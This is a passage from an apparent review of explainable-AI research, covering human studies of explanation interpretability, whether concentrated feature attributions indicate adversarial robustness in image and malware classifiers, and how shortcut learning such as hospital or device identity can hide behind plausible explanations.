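*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured time as well as accuracy. Participants used written rules to choose meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that outside knowledge couldn't help. They predicted a system's recommendation, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or decided whether changing one fact would change the answer. A recommendation can follow the rules and still be bad, so checking it against the rules doesn't catch every error.

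The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and analysed the results of 367 of the 900. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. One pair of experiments used rules with 2, 5 or 10 lines. Another pair introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which are combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Participants rated difficulty from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated effect of each addition, with medicines first and meals second.

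| Addition | Extra seconds | Extra rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One line of rules | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| One term in a rule's answer | 2.4 / 1.6 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| One new concept | 6.0 / 5.9 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| One repetition of the conditions | 1.9 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.07 |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect on time in both the meal and medicine settings. Lines and answer terms had a significant effect in only one setting, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

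None of these additions significantly changed accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some effects, since those people would probably have struggled most with long rules.

Every question depended on exactly three facts about the alien, so a count of relevant facts would have been the same throughout. Yet people took more than 20 seconds longer when the rules had five new concepts instead of one. They were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately instead of spelling it out in place. This matters for classifiers built on named concepts, because replacing several features with one concept shortens the list but gives the reader a new idea to learn.

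### Simple-looking maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods for images on 1,150 people. Participants studied images with a classifier's answers, and most also saw attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new images without maps, which required them to have learned something general about it. The usefulness score is each group's accuracy divided by that of people who had never seen maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped.

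They used three tasks:

- One classifier separated huskies from wolves by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM was the most useful method, with a score of 1.34.
- Another separated two families of leaves. Saliency (the plain gradient method) and SmoothGrad were the best, with scores of 1.13.
- The last often confused kit foxes with red foxes. No method improved on having no maps.

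Colin and colleagues say in their introduction that an explanation's complexity is one of the measures that appear to predict such failures better than faithfulness does, but the evidence for this is limited. They measured complexity as the file size of each map after JPEG compression. It was strongly linked to usefulness only for the huskies and wolves, where the simplest maps were the most useful. The result for leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity couldn't explain their failure.

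JPEG size is also very different from a concentration score. A broad, smooth patch compresses well even when it covers thousands of pixels, while a few hundred scattered dots compress badly. Grad-CAM had the simplest maps in the husky task, but in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, its maps scored as complex on the Gini index and entropy. The husky result therefore supports using maps that look simple, which may still have many important pixels.

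Faithfulness predicted usefulness poorly, and the correlation was negative if anything. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears, but not which ear shape it associates with a kit fox. The correlations are uncertain because they cover only six methods per task. Still, they suggest that a short list of features can fail because people also need to know what about each feature matters.

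### Why two features can be too many

The same problem occurs with numbers. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan on logistic regression models with only two features. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as the loan model does, then converts the total z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

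This conversion makes the weights hard to use. If a feature has a weight of 1.61, raising it by one unit multiplies the odds by e^1.61, or about 5, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| | Risk before | Odds before | Odds after | Risk after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10% | 0.11 | 0.56 | 36% | +26 |
| Bob | 25% | 0.33 | 1.67 | 62.5% | +37.5 |

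If the bank treats a risk of 50% or more as high, the same increase puts Bob in the high-risk group but not Alice.

Participants saw a model's weights, an input and the resulting probability, and had to say how the probability would change if one feature changed. They usually got the direction right, because it follows from the sign of the weight. They could choose one of four values for the size of the change, or "don't know". "Don't know" was the most common answer, followed by wrong values, and few answers were correct.

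The researchers also tested a version of each model that replaces the curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1. This version divides every weight by about 5.2, so 1.61 becomes 0.31, and one more unit adds 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob. Participants usually judged the size of the change correctly with it. The 95% interval for the improvement was 23 to 50 percentage points.

Dividing every weight by the same number leaves the shares unchanged, so every concentration score based on shares is identical for the two versions, even though people understood one far better than the other. A drawback of the straight line is that it rounds risks below about 7% to zero and those above about 93% to 100%.

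People were also bad at judging which model they understood. Thirteen participants found the straight-line version easier and one preferred the logistic version, but most said neither was easier.

### Do automatic scores match human ratings?

The largest comparison of concentration with human opinion is PASTA, a collection of ratings from *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 24 people to rate explanations of image classifiers. Twenty methods produced about 21,100 explanations, and five people rated each one.

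The table shows how the ratings of attribution maps correlated with three automatic metrics. For faithfulness, it lists the version with the highest correlations. Sensitivity is how much a map changes when the researchers add noise to the image.

| Question to the raters | Gini index | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the class? | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
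| Can the explanation be trusted? | −0.13 | 0.11 | −0.26 |
| Is it easy to understand? | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.16 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.18 |

More concentrated maps got slightly lower ratings, even for ease of understanding. With so many ratings, these correlations are clearly different from zero, but they are too weak to be useful. A correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The Gini index therefore can't replace human ratings.

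Inconsistent ratings don't seem to be the main reason. In the published version, Kazmierczak and colleagues report that one rater's answers correlated with the group's most common answer at 0.84 for trust and 0.72 for ease of understanding. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the group's answer includes the rater's own vote. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the ratings. Its predictions for new images and methods correlated with the actual ratings at about 0.49 for trust and 0.25 for ease of understanding, so the ratings follow patterns that the Gini index misses. The network gave high scores to large highlighted areas, which lower a concentration score.

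Optimizing an explanation to please raters can also make it less faithful. When the researchers adjusted one explanation only to maximize the network's predicted rating, that rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 out of 5, while the explanation's faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033.

The ratings measure people's opinions of explanations, not how well they use a classifier. On average, raters gave 3.46 out of 5 for ease of understanding but 2.82 for trust, so people can find an explanation clear without being convinced by it. All 24 raters lived in India and were under 40, and other groups might answer differently. But the bird study by Panousis and Marcos, which showed up to 70 concepts at a time, also found no significant correlation between sparsity and trust.

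### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies largely agree with these results. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with explanations of Bayesian optimization, a method for choosing which settings to try next. People reported more trust in the system when they were given explanations, with no significant difference between pictures, rules and ordinary language, but they did not rate the system as more understandable or predictable.

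*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) used people's behavior to measure how much they relied on a model. It tested counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the model's answer. People relied on the model significantly more when the explanation gave a range of values, but not when it gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features, so showing people less information isn't always better. Relying more on a model is also an improvement only when the model is right.

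The amount of information in the task may also affect reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes experiments on tasks with four, eight and twelve variables. People relied more on the AI as the number of variables grew, apparently to save mental effort, which could be harmful if the AI makes mistakes. However, these experiments varied the information in the task rather than the number of features in the explanation.

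Medium-length explanations may help people detect errors best. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) cites an experiment with explanations written by a language model. When the AI's reasoning was wrong, people found the errors more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how well explanations help to predict a language model's answers. It found that listing three important features instead of one didn't increase the benefit, and that whole sentences were more useful than isolated words. Researchers sometimes use language models instead of human participants in such tests, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanation. Their results therefore can't replace experiments with people.

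### Which outcomes improve?

The evidence suggests that people predict a model's output better when fewer features matter, provided they can see the weights in units they understand. It doesn't show that they detect the model's errors better. Visible weights made people worse at this in three of the four apartment experiments, and the number of features had no strong effect. There is no good evidence that having fewer features leads people to rely on a model appropriately. The evidence on stated trust is inconsistent. The small gain in the first apartment experiment didn't appear in the second, and the PASTA ratings point slightly the other way.

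Even the evidence that people predict a model's output better when it uses fewer features is about a hard count of features. The apartment study compared models with two and eight features, but a soft score can be high for a model that still shows its users eight weights. None of these studies tested a soft score directly by comparing two models with the same predictions and eight visible weights each, one with 80% of the total attribution on a single feature and the other with equal shares.

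## Are classifiers that rely on few features harder to fool?

A classifier is easy to fool if a small, deliberate change to an input reverses its decision, and robust if it withstands such changes. Some researchers have linked robustness to decisions that rely on a few features, and others to decisions that rely on many. Both can be right because they assume different kinds of change.

### Small changes everywhere or one large change

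Suppose a linear model answers "yes" if its score, the weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ of its inputs, is above zero. If each input xᵢ changes by δᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ. How far the score can fall depends on which changes are possible.

If every input can change by up to ε, the worst case is that all of them move by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Input i then costs ε × |wᵢ|, so

largest loss = ε × Σ |wᵢ|.

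If the limit applies to the total change instead, so that Σ |δᵢ| ≤ ε, no unit of change can cost more than the largest absolute weight. The worst case is to put the whole change into that one input, so

largest loss = ε × max |wᵢ|.

The table compares two models on a typical input of (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which has one strong feature and four weak ones.

| | One-feature model | Five-feature model |
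|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Score for the unchanged input | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Lowest score if every input can change by 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lowest score if the total change can be 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The one-feature model keeps the higher score when every input changes slightly, and the five-feature model keeps it when one input changes a lot. In practice, camera noise changes every pixel a little, while a loan applicant who lies about one missed payment changes a single input.

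Relying on few features helps against small changes to every input only if those changes are larger than the signal in the weak features. Each weak feature adds 0.2 to the score, and changing it can subtract up to ε, so including it lowers the worst-case score only if ε is above 0.2. If every input can change by only 0.1, the five-feature model's worst-case score is 1.3 and the one-feature model's is 0.9.

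These losses depend on the weights, whereas most concentration scores use attributions. The five-feature model has weights of equal size, but its first feature has 56% of the attribution for this input. A feature whose value is zero has no attribution, yet changing it can still cause as large a loss as its weight allows. Both formulas also assume that one unit of change means the same for every feature. That is reasonable for pixels and yes/no features, but not for a loan model in which one unit can be a missed payment or $10,000 of income.

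### Robust training and weak features

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, or robust training. It replaces each training example with the altered version that the current model handles worst. In their 2020 paper, Chalasani and colleagues worked out what this does to a linear model when every input can change by up to ε. If the label y is +1 or −1, ordinary training tries to make y × score large. Robust training tries to make

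y × score − ε × Σ |wᵢ|

large instead, so every bit of weight has a cost.

Their main theorem shows that this cost falls hardest on weak features. They first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes lie equally far on either side of zero. The strength aᵢ of a feature is then the average of y × xᵢ. A feature that averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other has a strength of 0.2. If its weight is positive, the expected change in that weight during one training step is at most

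c × (aᵢ − ε),

where c is never negative and is larger while the model still makes many errors. With a strength of 0.2 and an ε of 0.3, the limit is −0.1c, so the weight shrinks on average. In ordinary training ε is zero, and nothing in the formula forces the weight down.

The theorem covers an average training step, not the finished model, and it assumes that the feature is independent of the others within each class. It also implies that a weight of exactly zero starts to grow again, by c × aᵢ on average, so weak features should end up with weights close to zero but not exactly zero. This would raise a soft score such as the Gini index without necessarily lowering the hard count.

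For the same type of model, Chalasani and colleagues prove that robust training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable explanations. The penalty is the largest total Integrated Gradients attribution that an allowed change to the input can produce. They use it as a close but inexact measure of how much the explanation changes. So in linear models, one training method can make explanations both more concentrated and more stable. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measures the two properties separately.

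### Gini gained and accuracy lost

Chalasani and colleagues then tested robust training using neural networks on three image datasets and logistic regression on two tabular datasets. For comparison, they trained models in the ordinary way with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of the Integrated Gradients attributions, and by how many percentage points it lowered accuracy on unaltered test data.

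| Dataset | Gini gain, robust training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.6 | 0.022 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Robust training raised the Gini index on all five datasets. On the two tabular datasets, the weight penalty worked almost as well, and it reduced accuracy less on Spambase. This fits the formula above, because in a linear model both methods penalize the same sum. In the neural networks, the weight penalty had little effect on the attributions. A network can have many weights near zero in its inner layers and still respond to every pixel.

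The gains on images are modest. If some pixels share the attribution equally and the rest have none, a gain of 0.06 on MNIST means that about 47 fewer of the 784 pixels matter. Accuracy fell by almost five points on Fashion-MNIST, so the loss varies more than the paper's phrase "little or no drop" implies.

These experiments measure how robust training affects concentration. They don't test whether a model that is concentrated for some other reason is harder to fool. The Spambase model with the weight penalty would have been a good test case, because it was almost as concentrated as the robust one.

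### Networks with a hidden layer

Why robust training should have this effect in neural networks was unclear for several years. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result for networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε shrinks towards zero. Training then approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers achieve that loss, it approaches one that minimizes

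average of Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| + α × complexity.

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for input i, the average is over the data, and complexity measures how large the network's weights must be to produce the function f. α sets how much the complexity term counts. In a linear model, the gradients are the weights, so the first term is Σ |wᵢ| again. Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to push many of the values to zero or close to it.

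The theorem also holds for other limits on the changes. If the limit applies to the total change, the sum in the formula becomes the largest absolute gradient, and the penalty no longer favours reliance on a few features. The contrast between the two linear models above therefore also applies to these networks.

In this limit, robust training only chooses between equally accurate classifiers, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. In practice, robust training uses a fixed ε and often does reduce it. The theorem's training objective also matches robust training exactly only for certain loss functions. And a smaller sum of gradients doesn't guarantee higher concentration, because halving every gradient halves the sum but leaves all the shares unchanged. But in their experiments, Lunk and colleagues also measured the gradients with the Hoyer score and a thresholded count, and found that robust training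 made them sparser.

### When only a few features can change

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, expected the opposite, that classifiers relying on few features would be easier to fool. They studied classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from more than a million yes/no features, such as whether an app asks for permission to send text messages. An attacker can't change a yes/no feature by a small amount like 0.1, and changing too many features breaks the app. The realistic limit is therefore on how many features the attacker changes, so the features with the largest weights matter most.

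The researchers compared five classifiers: logistic regression, ridge regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a nonlinear SVM, and Sec-SVM, a linear SVM with a cap on the size of every weight. The cap follows from the formula for a limited total change, because it limits how much changing any single feature can shift the score. The comparison used two collections of apps, Drebin (about 127,000 apps from 2010 to 2012) and Tesseract (about 130,000 from 2014 to 2016).

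Sec-SVM detected slightly fewer malicious apps in ordinary tests, but it was particularly robust on both datasets. Fooling it required changing more than 20 features on average. This supports the idea that spreading weight across more features makes a classifier harder to fool, although the evidence comes from a single classifier designed for that purpose.

### Two measures of evenness

Melis and colleagues asked whether developers could recognize a robust classifier from its explanations alone. They used two measures of evenness, the opposite of concentration. Let m be the number of features in the calculation and F(k) the top-k share. Then

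E₁ = 2/(m − 1) × (m − Σ F(k)), with k running from 1 to m, and

E₂ = (sum of absolute attributions ÷ largest)/m.

E₁ and E₂ are both 1 when all features have equal shares. If one feature has the entire share, E₁ is 0 and E₂ is 1/m. Decisions A and B from the second section both have an E₁ of 0.25, but E₂ is 0.25 for A and 0.40 for B.

A and B tie on E₁ because it is the Gini index in reverse. The k-th smallest share, s₍ₖ₎, is part of exactly k of the top-k shares, so Σ F(k) = Σ k × s₍ₖ₎. The formula for the Gini index G, written for m features, can be rearranged to give

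Σ k × s₍ₖ₎ = (m + 1 + mG)/2.

Substituting this into the definition of E₁ gives

E₁ = 1 − G × m/(m − 1).

With five features and a Gini index of 0.60, this is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, as before. If m covers all the features, E₂ also equals 1 minus the area under the curve that Warnecke and colleagues use to measure sparseness.

The two 2020 papers therefore give opposite interpretations of concentration. The robust MNIST network's Gini index rose by 0.06, which Chalasani and colleagues count as an improvement. The same change lowers E₁ by 0.06, which Melis and colleagues would read as a warning. Each interpretation suits its own problem, since all the pixels of an image can change slightly, but only a few of an app's yes/no features can change at all. A high or low Gini index is evidence about robustness only when someone has specified the changes to expect.

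### How well does evenness predict robustness?

For each malicious app, Melis and colleagues calculated the evenness of its attributions and a robustness score. The score is close to 1 if the classifier still confidently recognizes the app after changes, and close to 0 if it is confidently wrong. They averaged the score over different numbers of changed features. The table shows the Spearman correlation between robustness and E₁ for Integrated Gradients attributions.

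| Classifier | Drebin | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear SVM | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Linear SVM | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |

All the correlations are positive, but they are much weaker on the newer apps in Tesseract. For ridge regression there, the correlation with E₂ is only 0.08. The paper's text reports p-values below 0.01 for every classifier on Tesseract, but its results table gives several larger ones for ridge regression.

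Changing the attribution method can reverse the result. With plain gradients instead of Integrated Gradients, the nonlinear SVM's correlation between robustness and E₁ on Tesseract was −0.64, and the Pearson correlation was −0.78. This means apps with more even explanations were easier to disguise. For the four linear classifiers, plain gradients are the same for every app, so no correlation can be calculated. Melis and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are unreliable for this purpose.

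The positive correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. A linear classifier applies the same weights to every app, so changing a given feature lowers the score by the same amount in each one. Apps differ in robustness mainly because some start further above the threshold. An app with many suspicious features may have both a high score and even attributions, which would produce a positive correlation whether or not evenness offered any protection. Researchers have to compare classifiers to find out whether an even one is more robust than a concentrated one, and this study had only five.

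Both measures of evenness are relative to the number of features, which is another problem when comparing apps. For one app, Sec-SVM had an E₂ of 0.66, and fooling it took 31 changes. For another, E₂ was 0.53, but fooling it took 39 changes. The attributions listed for these apps imply that their sum divided by the largest was about 28 for the first app and 108 for the second. The second explanation was less even but used far more features, so an effective number of features would have correctly ordered the apps by how many changes were needed.

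Calculating evenness takes one or a few gradients per app, while testing robustness directly can take thousands of calculations. Evenness could therefore help a developer shortlist classifiers of the same kind, but the developer would still need to test their robustness directly before making the final choice.

### Traffic signs and pruned networks

Later studies have not consistently found that robust training increases concentration. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognize American (LISA) and German (GTSRB) traffic signs. Besides robust training, they tried pruning the networks, removing 10% to 20% of the weights either before or after training. The table shows the change in the Gini index compared with ordinary training, across three gradient-based attribution methods.

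| Method | LISA | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training | −0.05 to −0.03 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| Pruning single weights before training | −0.06 to −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pruning whole units before training | −0.25 to −0.21 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Pruning after training | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

Robust training made the explanations less concentrated on LISA and slightly more concentrated on GTSRB. Allowing changes ten times as large during training made the LISA maps look sparser, but their Gini index stayed 0.01 to 0.03 below the ordinary network's, and accuracy fell from 97% to 93%. The researchers cite the small size of the images, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are also small and robust training raised the index on both.

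Pruning mostly left the Gini index unchanged or lowered it, and the largest rise in the table is 0.01. The largest drop came from removing whole units before training, which also reduced accuracy on LISA from 97.6% to 91.3%. Yet the maps of many pruned networks looked clearer to the researchers and followed the outline of the pedestrian on a sign. Suwal and colleagues suggest that pruning changes which pixels the network relies on but not how unevenly the attribution is spread, and the Gini index measures only that unevenness.

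They also report that pruning made explanations more faithful, because accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-ranked pixels. But the pruned network may just be more sensitive to missing pixels, which would make it easier to fool by covering part of a sign. The study doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities, since it measures accuracy, concentration and faithfulness but not robustness.

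A second study from the same group, *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit. The group pruned a network that sorts photographs into ten categories, and after each round they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained it. The Gini index rose at first, peaking at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients, and then levelled off. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86% even with 70% of the weights removed.

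That paper's abstract states that heavy pruning reduces sparsity, but its results section describes a plateau. The patterns that the network had learned changed more clearly. For parachutes, the unpruned network relied mostly on coloured canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, these patterns increasingly mixed with water, fabric folds and other textures. The concentration score barely reflected this change, and the study does not show that the smaller networks were harder to fool.

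### Robust versions of CLIP

The most recent comparison, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026), tests CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, against four robust versions of it. Other researchers had made these versions with two training methods (FARE and TeCoA), each at two strengths. The task was to use a brain scan to identify which photograph a person was looking at. The researchers covered parts of each photograph and mapped how much worse it then matched the scan. The maps therefore explain a match between a scan and a photograph, not a classifier's decision.

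| Version | Average Gini index | Average rank correlation with standard CLIP's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.23 | – |
| TeCoA, weaker | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| TeCoA, stronger | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| FARE, weaker | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| FARE, stronger | 0.27 | 0.34 |

The averages cover four people and 982 photographs. Robust training raised the Gini index by at most 0.03, and the rescaled entropy was about 0.99 for every version. This may be partly due to the method, a form of Occlusion, which also gave low Gini indices on aerial photographs. When Bok and colleagues reduced the maps to a coarser grid, they found a clearer difference in entropy, and the robust versions looked more concentrated.

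The locations of the important pixels changed much more than the Gini indices did. For the top 1% of pixels, the average overlap (IoU) between a robust version's maps and those of standard CLIP was below 0.1. Someone who saw only the Gini indices would conclude that robust training had hardly affected what the model relies on.

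## Does concentration show that the reasons are good?

A concentration score doesn't depend on which features a model uses, but a high score could still be an indirect sign that they are good reasons. The argument for using it that way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can inspect a decision that depends on only a few features.
2. Inspection reveals bad reasons.
3. Developers correct the bad reasons that inspection reveals.
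4. Therefore, concentrated models deserve more trust.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only for models that someone has inspected. A high score suggests that a model is easy to inspect, but whether to trust it depends on the results of the inspection.

Suppose inspectors find the misleading feature in 80% of the concentrated models that have one, but in only 20% of the models that have one and spread their decisions over many features. Developers then discard every model in which inspectors find a misleading feature.

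| Type of model | Misleading before inspection | Misleading after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 30% | 8% |
| Spread over many features | 30% | 26% |
| Concentrated, if misleading features are twice as common | 60% | 23% |

Without inspection, the concentrated models in the first row are no safer than the spread-out ones. In the last row, inspection does little more than cancel the concentrated models' higher starting risk. The argument therefore also depends on whether concentrated models are more likely to have bad reasons before inspection.

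The premise about inspection is the best supported of the three, since people in the apartment experiments could predict the output of a model with two visible weights. But a high score doesn't guarantee a short list of features, and a single feature, such as a pixel, can be meaningless to a reader.

### One hospital number or six symptoms

Suppose a developer trains two models to diagnose a disease, using equal numbers of patients from two hospitals. At Hospital A, a specialist centre, 90% of patients have the disease, compared with 10% at Hospital B. One model uses only the hospital's identification number and diagnoses everyone from Hospital A as ill. The other gives equal weight to six symptoms.

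| | Hospital model | Symptom model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Hospitals A and B | 90% | 85% |
| Effective number of features | 1 | 6 |
| Gini index (seven features available) | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy in a new hospital, where half the patients are ill | 50% | 84% |

In the new hospital, all patients have the same identification number, so the hospital model gives them all the same diagnosis. Yet on the original data it had the highest possible concentration and was more accurate than the symptom model. Any weighted average of the two measures would select the hospital model, and the symptom model wouldn't be on the Pareto front.

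The hospital number is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) lists hospital identity among the shortcuts that medical imaging models can use.

### Why networks settle on simple features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies which features a network learns when several predict the label. It measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

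In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The researchers trained four network designs on the combined images, then shuffled one half at random between images to find out which half the networks used. Shuffling the digits reduced the predictions to chance, while shuffling the photographs had almost no effect, so all four designs relied entirely on the digits.

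Networks trained on artificial data did the same. Given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network used only the simple one, even when that feature was right only 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks then reached about 95% accuracy, although they could reach 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature. Combining several networks or using robust training didn't solve the problem.

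If a score counted each of these features once, such a network would have an effective number of 1, the best possible result. But a simple feature can involve many inputs. The digit covers many pixels, and Shah and colleagues mixed the features in their artificial data so that each was spread over all the inputs. A score calculated from the raw inputs could therefore miss the network's dependence on a single feature.

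Shah and colleagues also proved that networks with one hidden layer have this bias on a simplified dataset. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues defined features more rigorously and showed that the same type of network has the bias.

Later work suggests that the bias isn't inevitable. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation function, the formula that each unit of a network applies to its input, and could make the network rely more on either half of such combined images. With enough training, though, the network still came to rely mainly on simple features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports networks that use the photographs, based on the top-ranked components of what a network learns.

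The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length to minimize, in bits, is

cost of describing the model + N × extra cost per example,

where N is the number of training examples. A simple model is cheap to describe but predicts less well, so each example costs more. With invented costs, the best choice changes as follows.

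| Feature used | Cost of the model | Extra cost per example | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (simple shortcut) | 100 | 0.5 | Below 3,000 |
| Digit shape (the real reason) | 1,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 to 40,000 |
| Watermarks (complex shortcut) | 5,000 | 0.1 | Above 40,000 |

More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of digits whose colours and watermarks also predicted the label in the training data. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed points at which models switched features correlated at 0.976. The theory considers only models that each use separate features, but real models often mix several partly useful ones.

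The watermarks were in a single column of pixels, while the digits covered a larger area. A pixel-based concentration score could therefore rise when the network started relying on the watermark instead of the digit, although Marty and colleagues didn't calculate one.

### Would an inspector notice?

Defenders of concentration can reply that the hospital model is the easiest one to reject. Anyone who sees that it uses only an identification number will know something is wrong, but the same number could go unnoticed among 300 features. This reply is convincing when the shortcut is visible and clearly named, like the header words in the LIME newsgroup experiment. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions models that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. A drain is a treatment for the condition, so a radiologist who saw the attribution concentrated on it would recognize the problem.

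A study of photoacoustic imaging, which uses laser pulses and ultrasound to examine tissue, shows how far this reply holds. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect narrowed leg arteries. The scans, of 142 healthy people and 153 patients, came from two devices of the same model. When the training data linked disease to one device, the networks learned to recognize the device. They performed well on test data with the same link, but worse as the link weakened or reversed.

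An inspector could have noticed part of the problem in the Grad-CAM maps. As the link became stronger, the maps increasingly highlighted areas above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose. At the strongest link, they showed an arc of device noise.

But the devices left traces throughout the images. A network could tell the devices apart almost perfectly from a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original image (an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model could therefore rely on the device while its attributions were spread over ordinary tissue, giving it a low concentration score and a map that looked medically reasonable. The identification number in the invented example is easy to spot only because it has its own column in the data.

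Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images even when experts can't see any sign of it. Highlighting the pixels a network relies on wouldn't help an inspector who sees nothing unusual in them.

Other shortcuts look like good reasons. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, published in March 2026, a model meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene may instead recognize microsatellite instability, another tumour characteristic that often occurs with those mutations. A pathologist who saw the model highlight tissue with this instability might well accept the tissue as relevant to cancer, but the prediction becomes unreliable when the instability and the mutations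 don't occur together.

The Warwick researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. For some tasks, the models' accuracy was just over 80%, compared with about 75% from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess. Accuracy fell substantially within groups of similar patients, such as those with high-grade breast cancer. The underlying paper, *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, attributes this to strong links between biomarkers and other patient characteristics in the training data. Testing the models within subgroups revealed a problem that someone looking only at a list of plausible features could easily have missed.

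### Testing for a shortcut without inspecting features

Researchers can also look for a shortcut by changing the training data. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi did this in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026) with networks that distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in microscope images from several medical centres.

One experiment compared two networks on the same test images from a centre called Asterand. The first network was trained without any Asterand images. The second network's training data also included Asterand's squamous cell images, but not its adenocarcinoma images.

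| Asterand images used in training | Errors on adenocarcinoma | Errors on squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 256 (19%) | 149 of 257 (58%) |
| Squamous cell only | 198 of 256 (77%) | 2 of 257 (1%) |

After training on Asterand's squamous cell images, the network also classified most of Asterand's adenocarcinoma images as squamous cell. It appears to have learned that an image from Asterand means squamous cell carcinoma, much as the invented hospital model learned that Hospital A means disease.

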